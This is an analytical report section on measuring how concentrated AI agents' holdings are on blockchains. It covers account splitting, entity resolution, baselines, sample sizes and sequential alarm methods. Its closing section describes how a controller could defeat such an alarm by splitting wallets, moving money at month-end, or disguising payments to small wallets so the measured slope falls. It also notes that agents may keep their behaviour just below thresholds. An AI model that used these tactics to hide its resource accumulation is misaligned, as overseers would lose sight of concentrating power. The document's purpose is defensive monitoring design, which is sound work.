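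## When one controller uses many accounts

Account splitting, or spreading one controller's holdings over several accounts, costs almost nothing on most blockchains, and people often have ordinary reasons for it. Computer scientists call the extra accounts Sybils. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) quotes bitcoin.org's advice to use a new address for each payment received, which protects privacy. It also describes people who open many accounts to collect the rewards that some platforms give to every user. The owner of several AI agents might split its money for neither reason, simply by giving each agent its own wallet.

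### What splitting does to the statistics

Suppose the controller of the largest of the ten wallets splits its 60 units equally among six wallets, and nobody gains or loses anything that month.

| Statistic | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| Number of wallets | 10 | 15 |
| HHI | 3,934 | 934 |
| Gini (uncorrected) | 0.664 | 0.349 |
| Largest wallet's share | 60% | 15% |
| Hill estimate of alpha, with a threshold of 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
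| Size slope for the month | 0 | −0.33 |

If a holder with percentage share s divides it equally among k accounts, its contribution to the HHI falls from s² to s²/k. For a 60% share split across six accounts, it falls from 3,600 points to 600. Any split lowers the HHI, because the squares of the parts add up to less than the square of the whole.

Splitting a wallet distorts the size slope most. The original wallet seems to shrink from 60 to 10, a log growth of −1.79, and the five new wallets drop out of the regression because they had no balance at the start of the month. A single split by the largest holder therefore hides the slope of 0.02 an analyst hopes to detect.

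Measuring accounts instead of controllers does not change the tail exponent, alpha, if every controller splits its money equally among the same number of accounts, but it raises alpha if larger controllers use more accounts. For example, if a controller with a hundred times as much money uses ten times as many accounts, a true alpha of 1.5 is measured as 2.0. In a pure power law, the estimated share of the top 1 per cent would then be 10 per cent, when the true share is 21.5 per cent.

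The Gini can rise or fall when one controller splits its money across accounts. Yaish and colleagues give the example of two holders with 10 units each, one of whom splits its money into 9 and 1. The Gini rises from 0 to 0.30, although the two holders still have equal amounts. In the ten-wallet example, moving one unit from the largest wallet into a new one raises the Gini from 0.664 to 0.676. The Gini measured across accounts can therefore be higher than the true Gini across controllers. Yaish and colleagues present their example as if it applied to every measure that falls when the rich give to the poor. The HHI is one of those measures, but in their example it drops from 5,000 to 4,550 because it also depends on the number of holders.

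In the AITRAP arena, merging seats that had the same controller raised the Gini coefficient, so splitting resources across seats had made the agents look more equal than they were.

Even the HHI stops being a lower bound when several people keep their money in one account, as the customers of an exchange do.

### Why no measure of inequality is immune

Economists usually want a measure of inequality to have four properties:

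- **Scale independence:** doubling everyone's holdings leaves the measure unchanged.
- **Population insensitivity:** duplicating the whole population leaves it unchanged, so holdings of 5 and 10 are as unequal as holdings of 5, 10, 5 and 10.
- **Symmetry:** it makes no difference which holder has which amount.
- **The transfer principle:** if a richer holder gives money to a poorer one, and doesn't become the poorer of the two, the measure falls.

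The Gini has all four. The HHI lacks population insensitivity, since duplicating the population halves it.

Yaish and colleagues add a fifth property, Sybil-proofness, meaning the measure stays the same when holders split their money across several accounts. They prove that no Sybil-proof measure can satisfy the transfer principle.

The proof needs only one holder with 1 unit, who could keep it in two accounts of 0.5 or in accounts of 0.9 and 0.1. A Sybil-proof measure must give both arrangements the same value, because both are splits of the same holding. But moving 0.4 from the larger account to the smaller turns the second arrangement into the first, and the transfer principle requires the measure to fall, so no measure can satisfy both requirements. They conflict because an observer who sees accounts of 0.9 and 0.1 can't know whether they belong to two unequal holders or to one.

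A milder requirement, that the measure be zero when all holdings are equal and above zero otherwise, also fails. Two holders with 5 and 10 are unequal, but if the second splits its money evenly between two accounts, the ledger shows three equal accounts of 5 and the measure drops to zero.

Any list of accounts could belong to a single holder, so a Sybil-proof measure can depend only on the total held across the accounts. If it must also be independent of scale, it is a constant. Sybil-proof measures can therefore show how much money agents hold altogether, but not how it is divided. That total is still worth tracking, because the combined holdings of AI systems are a concern in themselves and splitting them across accounts cannot hide them.

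The theorem assumes an observer who knows nothing about who controls which account, and controllers who can open as many accounts as they like. Yaish and colleagues suggest studying what becomes possible when the number of Sybils is limited. For the HHI there is a simple answer. If no controller has more than k accounts, the true HHI is at most k times the observed one, because the square of a sum of k shares is never more than k times the sum of their squares. After the split in the ten-wallet example, the observed HHI is 934 and k is 6, so the true HHI lies between 934 and 5,604. (It is 3,934.)

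This bound is useless against an operator like lnpay, which ran 337 wallets on x402. It could be useful to a wallet company that verifies its customers and limits how many accounts each may open. If the limit is five and the observed HHI is 100, the true HHI is at most 500.

### One ledger, many answers

Even when every balance is public, an analyst has to decide which accounts to count and which to merge. The table shows the HHI of balances that Liu and colleagues calculated for Chainlink and Uniswap under each rule for doing so.

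| Rule | Chainlink HHI | Uniswap HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Every address with a balance | 135 | 872 |
| Only addresses that moved tokens during the 90 days | 135 | 2,336 |
| Leaving out the burn address | 135 | 949 |
| Leaving out the burn address and the project's own holdings | 115 | 109 |
| Merging addresses that carry the same operator's label | 562 | 962 |

People destroy tokens by sending them to a burn address, which nobody can spend from. Uniswap's burn address holds 10.8 per cent of the supply, and removing it raises the HHI because everyone else's share grows. Contracts belonging to the Uniswap project hold another 28 per cent, and removing those as well cuts the HHI to 109. The figure of 2,336 comes about because only 4 per cent of Uniswap's holders moved any tokens during the period, and the project's treasury and trading contracts dominate that group.

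The choice of period affects the measured concentration of payments. Averaging 13 weekly figures gives an HHI of 421 for Chainlink payments, while pooling the whole period gives 230.

Merging wallets that share a controller changed the Gini by less than 0.003 throughout. Chainlink, for example, keeps its reserve in seven wallets, each with 3 per cent of the supply. Counted separately, they contribute 7 × 3², or 63 points, to the HHI, but counted as one holder they contribute 21², or 441 points. The Gini barely changes because it weights each holding by its rank. These wallets are at or near the top of a list of 885,011 addresses either way, so merging them hardly changes their ranks as a fraction of the list.

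Splitting the largest of the ten wallets changed the Gini a lot only because there were so few wallets. If 990 empty wallets join the ten, the same split lowers the Gini only from 0.997 to 0.990, while the HHI still falls from 3,934 to 934. So on a large ledger, a steady Gini is not evidence that wallets haven't been split.

Many tiny accounts have the reverse effect. In one week of the study, scammers posing as Chainlink sent tiny amounts to hundreds of thousands of addresses. The Gini of the amounts each address received rose to 0.999 and fell back within a week, while the HHI of payments barely moved.

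The merged figures are probably too low, because the public labels cover only about a third of weekly payments by value, and Liu and colleagues left unlabelled addresses separate. The label database also changes without notice. It lost 173 of its 29,945 entries in four days in August 2026, so two analysts using the same method a week apart could group the addresses differently.

### Finding the accounts that belong together

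The x402 study found its few dominant operators by entity resolution, the grouping of accounts that appear to have one controller.

The simplest test for a single controller is whether the accounts share a funder. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* applies this test to the payers of the busiest addresses. The study leaves out exchanges, because otherwise it would group everyone who had withdrawn money from the same exchange under one controller. The test therefore misses anyone who funds each wallet through an exchange. The three self-paying wallets got their first money from two exchanges, Binance and Gate, so the best evidence that they share a controller is that they stopped at almost the same time.

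The study's stronger test checks whether the seller's address sends the money it receives back to the wallet that funded its payers. An ordinary payment stays with the seller, and the facilitator has no reason to return it to the payer's funder. In one group, the receiving address took in 422,064 dollars and returned all of it to the funding wallet.

Timing can add to the evidence that one controller uses many accounts. In the group that includes t54, 70 per cent of payers made their first x402 payment on the same day. Regular intervals are weaker evidence, because a genuine agent on a schedule also pays at exact intervals.

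The common-funder test wrongly groups separate customers together when a wallet company funds all their agents from one treasury. If the company funds 1,000 customers' agents with equal balances, the HHI is 10 points by customer but 10,000, the maximum, by funder. Checking whether money returns to the funder usually distinguishes such a company from an operator faking demand, because sellers keep what honest customers pay them. This check fails if the customers' agents buy services from the wallet company itself, since their payments then go back to the treasury.

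Another test uses the points where money leaves the blockchain. An exchange gives each customer a personal deposit address, so wallets that send money to the same deposit address very likely have the same owner. *Tutela* (2022), a paper on a privacy tool of that name, finds these addresses by looking for ones that receive money and soon forward a similar amount to the exchange's main address. With a version of this method, *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) merged 6.8 million addresses, only 2.9 per cent of all Ethereum addresses, into 1.4 million groups. The method would not link the accounts of an agent that spends an allowance and never cashes out.

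Nobody has a reliable list of true controllers to check these tests against. The tests also work best on careless operators. A controller who funds each wallet from a different exchange account, varies the timing and never gathers the money in one place would probably escape them all, and some cryptographic tools guarantee that outsiders cannot link two addresses. Another approach is to remove the reward for splitting resources across accounts. In the payment system that Zhang and colleagues propose, opening more fake accounts does not increase the total payment capacity that honest agents extend to the group.

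### Owner, operator, agent or model

Even with perfect records of who controls each account, an analyst would still have to choose what to group accounts by. An agent has an owner, who is entitled to its money, and an operator, who runs it and can stop it. It may run as several copies at once, and it uses a model that thousands of other agents may share.

An agent's registered owner is often not its operator. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that eight addresses associated with seven platforms received 9,726 agents at registration, 5.6 per cent of the total on three blockchains. One of the platforms, Olas, keeps 605 agents in a shared contract, and each represents a separate service. Grouping agents by the registered owner's address would treat the 605 as having one holder, even if different parties run the services.

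How holdings are grouped can reverse the conclusion about whether they are concentrating. Suppose two owners, A and B, each have one agent on model X and one on model Y.

| Agent | Owner | Model | Holding in January | Holding in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | X | 40 | 30 |
| 2 | A | Y | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | B | X | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | B | Y | 10 | 10 |

| Grouped by | HHI in January | HHI in December |
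|---|---|---|
| Agent | 3,400 | 3,000 |
| Owner | 5,000 | 5,800 |
| Model | 6,800 | 5,000 |

Holdings became more concentrated among owners and less concentrated among agents and models. All three results are correct. Grouping by controller, whether owner or operator, is useful when the concern is a few powerful people or firms, while grouping by agent is useful when the concern is AI systems with goals of their own.

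Grouping agents by model shows how many might fail or change course together, though the model's developer does not control their money. On the trading platform where 86 of 91 active agents ran on one model, if every agent held the same amount, the HHI would be 110 by agent and over 8,900 by model.

### Reporting a range

Liu and colleagues recommend reporting concentration as a range, together with the choices behind it. For agents, those choices would be the minimum balance, the types of address left out, the period, the date of any labels and the rule for merging accounts. The low end of the range would treat every account as separate, and the high end would merge all accounts that any of the tests connects. If the tests connected all six wallets in the ten-wallet example, the HHI would range from 934 to 3,934.

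A range this wide may not support any decision. Uniswap's HHI is above or below the American merger threshold, depending on the rule, and people will quote whichever end of the range supports their view on intervention.

Much of Uniswap's range comes from combining figures that measure different things. The 2,336 figure covers addresses that moved tokens during the 90 days, while the 109 figure covers all holders other than the project itself. Groupings by owner and by model also measure different things, so each should have its own figure, with a range that reflects only uncertainty about who controls which accounts.

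A wide range of estimates can also be enough to support a conclusion. Every figure for Chainlink's balances, from 115 to 562, is far below 1,800, so the choice of rule doesn't change the conclusion, though better labels might. An early warning depends more on whether the HHI is rising than on its level. If it rises whether or not the analyst merges the doubtful accounts, the doubt about them doesn't matter much.

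The objection is strongest when the two ends of the range would lead to different decisions. An operator can widen the range on purpose by opening more wallets, and an analyst who picks a grouping after seeing the results can get almost any answer. The best protection is to choose one main grouping in advance. For agents, a reasonable choice is to group by controller and merge accounts only when they share a funder and at least one other test also links them. That rule will miss some splits, but nobody can adjust it later to suit a conclusion. If merging the doubtful accounts would change the decision, the analyst can ask the wallet company, whose customer records may show whether the six wallets belong to one customer or to six.

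## How many agents and months an alarm needs

Once an analyst has decided which accounts to group together, they need to allow for chance. Random growth alone concentrates holdings, so an alarm is useful only if it goes off when holdings concentrate faster than random growth would explain.

### A year of luck

In the chance-only baseline, the variances of the independent monthly shocks add up, so the variance of log size rises by the same amount every month. In the example population, the variance starts at 1.5², or 2.25, and rises by 0.3², or 0.09, a month. After a year it is 3.33, a standard deviation of 1.82.

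If holdings are log-normal and s is the standard deviation of log size, then:

Gini = erf(s / 2)

Here erf is the error function, which most spreadsheets include. With a size slope of 0.02, existing differences in log size also grow by 2 per cent a month, so each month's variance is the previous month's times 1.02², plus 0.09.

| Month | Gini, luck only | Gini, slope of 0.02 | Top 1% share, luck only | Top 1% share, slope of 0.02 |
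|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 23% | 26% |
| 6 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 26% | 32% |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 31% | 46% |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 41% | 77% |

The evidence is therefore the gap between the two columns, not a rising Gini by itself. That gap is only 0.03 after three months and 0.08 after twelve.

Physicists have found the same upward drift in the yard-sale model, in which pairs of agents repeatedly bet part of the poorer one's holding on a fair coin. *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource* (2026) cites work according to which the Gini in such models only ever rises if the number of agents is fixed and nothing redistributes wealth. In the paper's own model, agents can lose everything and drop out. The distribution among the survivors eventually keeps a constant shape, and the Gini then rises only because more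 and more agents have nothing. An analyst who excluded empty accounts would see a constant Gini, so the baseline has to treat empty accounts the same way the real data does.

The baseline also depends on the size of the random shocks. If shocks moved holdings by 0.48 a month instead of 0.3, they alone would raise the Gini to 0.89 in a year, the same value that a slope of 0.02 produces with the smaller shocks. To measure the shocks, the analyst needs records of individual agents' growth, which would also give the slope.

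Newcomers slow the drift. If 5 per cent of agents shut down each month and newcomers with the original spread of sizes replace them, the variance after a year is 3.04 instead of 3.33, and it never rises above 3.96.

### Baselines from real agents

Resampling avoids the need for a formula. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* built its baseline by drawing 1,000 random samples from the agents that had chosen songs independently. Each sample had 720 agents, the same number as each world in which agents could see earlier choices. The sizes need to match because the Gini can change with the number of agents. In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026), which measured how unequally teams of AI agents divided up reasoning work, the Gini rose from 0.20 with 8 agents to 0.39 with 512. Changing the random seed typically moved it by only about 0.02.

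The baseline can also change with the model. In the song experiment, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average Gini of 0.53 when they chose independently, compared with 0.40 for the other models. An operator who upgraded all its agents to reasoning models might therefore see inequality jump even if no agent had influenced another.

When a process can't be simulated or rerun, ordinary dates can serve as a baseline. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* used this method to judge whether jumps in daily x402 payments were unusual. It measured the jump in the same way on 159 days that were at least two weeks from any known event. The jumps at the start and end of the self-payment campaign were far outside the range of those 159 jumps. The same method could work for holdings, but with monthly data it would take years to collect enough ordinary months.

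### 784 agent-months

The standard error of the size slope is the standard deviation of the shocks divided by the standard deviation of log size and by √N, where N is the number of agent-months. In the example population, it is 0.2/√N. To have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, a slope must be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting a slope of 0.02 therefore takes (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.02)², or 784 agent-months.

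| Size slope | A 10-to-1 lead after a year | Agent-months needed | Agents, over 12 months | Agents, over 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 13 to 1 | 3,136 | 262 | 1,046 |
| 0.02 | 18.5 to 1 | 784 | 66 | 262 |
| 0.05 | 62 to 1 | 126 | 11 | 42 |

These figures are slight overestimates, because sizes spread out during the year, which makes the slope easier to measure. Allowing for that, about 44 agents would be enough instead of 66. But the shock size of 0.3 is invented, and if real shocks are twice as large, an alarm needs four times as many agent-months as the table shows. One month of records from a few hundred real agents would remove most of this uncertainty.

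The calculation also assumes that the analyst has removed the biases in the slope. Differences in ability can produce a false slope of 0.0185, which would set off the alarm about three times in four with 784 agent-months.

### When more agents do not help

Shared shocks distort the slope when they favour large agents in some months and small agents in others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar models and overlapping training data may adopt similar strategies without colluding, which is a reason to expect such shocks.

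If such shocks make the true slope vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting an average slope of 0.02 over a year takes 189 agents instead of 66. If the standard deviation is 0.03, even an unlimited number of agents would need 18 months. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes a similar limit on reducing financial risk. In its mathematical model, dividing a fleet of agents into segments affects how far trouble spreads, but the minimum risk falls only if someone prevents or removes the exposure that the agents share.

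A shared model causes a different problem, which is easier to fix. Suppose the agents run on five models, and agents on the same model have shocks with a correlation of 0.3 and sizes with a correlation of 0.2. A simple regression would need about 285 agents for a year. If the analyst gives each model its own intercept each month, so that agents are compared only with others on the same model, 58 are enough. The separate intercepts also remove any differences in ability that come from the model. Recording which model each agent uses can therefore reduce the number of agents needed by more than two hundred.

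When balances are noisy, tracking agents for longer helps more than tracking more of them. With temporary noise of 0.3, and an earlier balance as the measure of size, the test needs about 81 agents with a year of growth but about 2,350 with one month. The errors in neighbouring months have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel over a year.

### The three kinds of statistic compared

| | Size slope | Gini, HHI and top shares | Tail exponent |
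|---|---|---|---|
| Data for a slope of 0.02 | 262 agents for 3 months, or 66 for 12 | Every large balance, plus a reliable baseline | 44,000 agents after 3 months, or 3,200 after 11 |
| How early it responds | From the first month | Gini 0.03 above the baseline after 3 months | From the first month if size is an advantage, but after years in the far tail if not |
| Main sources of error | Temporary balances, missing failures, ability, owners' deposits | Wrong baseline, population growth, empty or split accounts | Choice of threshold, log-normal tails, split accounts |

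Unlike shares, the slope can be interpreted without estimating how much luck to expect. But someone who has only a list of balances has to use shares.

### The cost of checking every week

A 5 per cent false-alarm rate applies to a single test. Over 52 independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 per cent. The chance falls to 73 per cent if the analyst counts only positive slopes as alarms.

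Most monitoring re-tests a growing pile of data, so the weekly results are not independent. This makes a false alarm less likely than it would be with independent results, but the risk is still large. In 1969 Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that testing accumulating data 50 times, each at the 5 per cent level, gives at least one false positive about 32 per cent of the time. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in simulation. The chance that an ordinary confidence interval had missed the true value at least once started at the intended 10 per cent and rose quickly as data accumulated.

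The crudest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent level among the 52 tests, so that each uses about 0.1 per cent. The analyst would then need to have accumulated about 1,700 agent-months by any given test, instead of 784. Two other methods work better.

### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long used the cumulative-sum chart to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. It adds up small deviations that would mean little individually. For the size slope it works like this:

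1. Each month, estimate the slope from that month's growth alone and divide it by its standard error.
2. Subtract an allowance, which is half the slope to be detected, also in standard errors.
3. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total passes a limit chosen in advance.

With about 66 agents, a month's slope has a standard error of 0.025. A true slope of 0.02 is 0.8 standard errors, so the allowance is half of that, 0.4. The table uses a limit of 3.5 and invented data.

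| Month | Estimated slope | In standard errors | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | −0.005 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 3.8 |

The alarm goes off in month six, although no single month would have been statistically significant.

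By a standard approximation, this chart gives a false alarm about once every 116 months when size has no effect, and it detects a slope of 0.02 after eight or nine months on average. It would detect a slope of 0.05 in about three months. With 262 agents, an adjusted chart with the same false-alarm rate would detect the 0.02 slope in about three months.

The running total accumulates bias as well as evidence. The chart may never raise an alarm if unremoved noise lowers every estimate by 0.04, and it certainly will if ability raises every estimate. The analyst should therefore subtract the simulated baseline's slope from the estimates before starting the chart.

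### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value at one sample size, fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95 per cent chance that they all contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that the guarantee therefore holds even if the analyst checks the data continuously and stops at any moment for any reason.

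To apply one to the size slope:

1. For each agent-month, take the agent's log size minus the month's average and multiply it by the agent's growth minus the month's average. Divide by the variance of log size. The average of these values is the slope.
2. After N agent-months, calculate their average and their standard deviation, which is about 0.2 in the example population.
3. Calculate the margin with a formula from Waudby-Smith and colleagues:

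margin = standard deviation × √[ 2(Nρ² + 1) / (N²ρ²) × ln( √(Nρ² + 1) / 0.05 ) ]

4. Raise the alarm if the average minus the margin is above zero.

The constant ρ (rho) determines the sample size at which the sequence is most precise, and the analyst has to fix it beforehand. A value of 0.1 suits samples of around a thousand. With 66 agents, the margins are:

| Months of data | Ordinary margin | Confidence-sequence margin |
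|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 24 | 0.010 | 0.015 |

The confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as the ordinary confidence interval. Detecting a slope of 0.02 with 80 per cent probability takes about 1,520 agent-months, or 127 agents for a year, nearly twice as many as a single test needs. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe a version that holds at every sample size and stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

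The formula above is a large-sample approximation that assumes independent observations. If agents share shocks, the monthly slopes are the only independent observations, and a dozen slopes are too few for the approximation. *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes* (2024) mentions versions designed for regression coefficients and for averages of heavy-tailed data, and these may fit better.

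A confidence sequence is also slow to detect a change that begins late. Suppose size gives no advantage for two years and then the slope becomes 0.02. After the third year, the average slope over all three years is 0.0067, about half the margin for 66 agents, so the sequence raises no alarm. The cumulative-sum chart resets to zero during the quiet years and would typically detect the change within nine months. The chart is the better alarm, but the sequence is more useful for reporting how large the slope has been.

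### One procedure

The pieces fit together as follows:

1. **Write the plan before looking at the data.** It should fix the main grouping of accounts, the minimum balance, the slope worth detecting and the limit for the alarm.
2. **Build the baseline.** In each month, shuffle the growth rates at random among the agents, which breaks any link between size and growth but keeps the real shocks. Repeat this 1,000 times and record the slope and the Gini each time. Shuffling would assign small agents' failures to large agents, so failures need a simulation with a closing level instead.
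3. **Track the slope each month** with the cumulative-sum chart, using an earlier balance as the measure of size and a separate intercept for each model.
4. **Break down the growth of the largest holders.** Suppose the wallet with 60 units grows to 69, with 5 units from its owner, 3 from another wallet with the same controller and 1 from customers. Its growth from earnings is 0.017 in log terms, while its balance suggests 0.14.
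5. **If the alarm goes off, compare shares with the baseline**, and the tail exponent too if there are thousands of agents.
6. **Investigate by hand.** Ask wallet companies who controls the leading accounts, and look for a changed price, a new model or a single campaign that would explain the result.

The slope and the shares in step 5 come from the same balances, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. For example, a mislabelled deposit to the largest wallet would raise both. The sources of growth in step 4 are better evidence because they depend on who paid whom.

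### False alarms and late ones

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common concentration is, and nobody knows this for agents. Suppose an institute tests 100 separate groups of agents once each, using 784 agent-months of data per group, and 5 groups have a slope of 0.02. It will detect about four of them. Chance will produce a significant positive slope in about 2.5 per cent of the other 95, causing two or three false alarms. If only one group in 100 is concentrating, about three in four alarms will be false.

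A stricter test produces fewer false alarms but misses more groups. At the 1 per cent level, the institute would have a false alarm in about half of its testing rounds, but it would detect only three of the five groups. Restoring the 80 per cent chance of detection would take 1,168 agent-months per group.

Delay does little harm at first but more as time passes. With a slope of 0.02, a lead that began at 10 to 1 grows from 18.5 to 22 during a three-month delay at the end of the first year, and from 41 to 51 during the same delay a year later. An analyst therefore has time to wait for more data early on.

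The right limit also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm that freezes wallets hurts owners who have done nothing wrong, but one that leads only to a request for records takes a few days of work, so a low limit makes sense in that case. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes graded responses for markets of AI agents. Automatic "circuit breakers" would first raise transaction costs or limit the activity of particular agents, and would pause the whole market only as a last resort. After a halt, trading would resume once an investigation was complete.

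### What others propose to monitor

The same paper, from Google DeepMind, comes closest to proposing an alarm for concentrated resources. It recommends continuously tracking the distribution of computing power and "concentration of power", and it lists one group of agents monopolising resources among the triggers for a circuit breaker. Every agent would have a permanent identity tied to a verified legal owner, which would make it much easier to find who controls it. But the paper does not name a statistic, a threshold or an amount of data, and it describes a proposed market that operators would wall off from the wider economy.

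Government monitoring has started with agents' tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes a monitor that the UK AI Security Institute runs with the Bank of England. It tracks public software that gives agents new abilities, and it found that the number of packages able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Such tools can appear months before large companies offer the same feature, so the monitor could show when agents are about to gain access to a new kind of resource. It cannot show what agents hold, and downloads are not evidence that anyone used the tool.

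For payments, Stein suggests tracking agents' share of all transactions, how concentrated they are in particular markets or periods, how correlated agents' actions are, and early signs of stress. These are mostly measures of flow. Stein doesn't specify what level of concentration would be dangerous.

*Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026) proposes that regulators try to predict crashes by measuring how similarly AI trading systems interpret market data. This measure would also help with the slope test, since it would roughly show how many agents in a sample count as independent.

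Limits on individual agents are a poor substitute for any of this. *Agent Contracts* (2026) suggests simple rules such as a warning when an agent has used 80 per cent of its budget. If one agent has a budget of a million dollars and 99 others have a hundred dollars each, this rule gives no warning as long as every agent stays below 80 per cent.

Another option is to design the market so that agents start equal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues discuss giving each person's agent the same starting endowment to bid for shared resources. This equality would not last unless the endowments were renewed. If agents could keep and reinvest their gains, monthly shocks of 0.3 would raise the Gini from 0 to 0.54 within a year by luck alone.

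### Controllers who know the test

Anyone who knows which statistic triggers an alarm can try to keep it low, for example by splitting a large holding or moving money out on the last day of each month. Using average balances, or counting on randomly chosen days, would make the month-end transfers ineffective.

A controller can also hide a size advantage by making small agents appear to grow. Suppose 1,000 agents have a slope of 0.02 and a median holding of 100 dollars. Their largest controller opens 50 wallets with 5 dollars each and pays each one 1.75 dollars in the first month, disguising the payments as purchases. The measured slope falls from 0.02 to about 0.001. The controller keeps all the money, tying up 250 dollars and moving less than 90 a month. It would have to open new small wallets as the old ones grew, but operators on x402 have shown that software can easily run hundreds. The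 best defence is to check whether the payments came from outside the controller's own group. A minimum balance would also help, but it would exclude real small agents.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their behaviour just below any fixed threshold. They recommend hidden triggers that change, like those in financial audits. However, the plan must be fixed in advance, and the public could not tell whether the analyst had changed a hidden rule after seeing the results. One solution is to deposit the plan with an independent auditor, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, and release the text a year later. Controllers could not read the limit while it was in force, and anyone could check afterwards that it had not changed.
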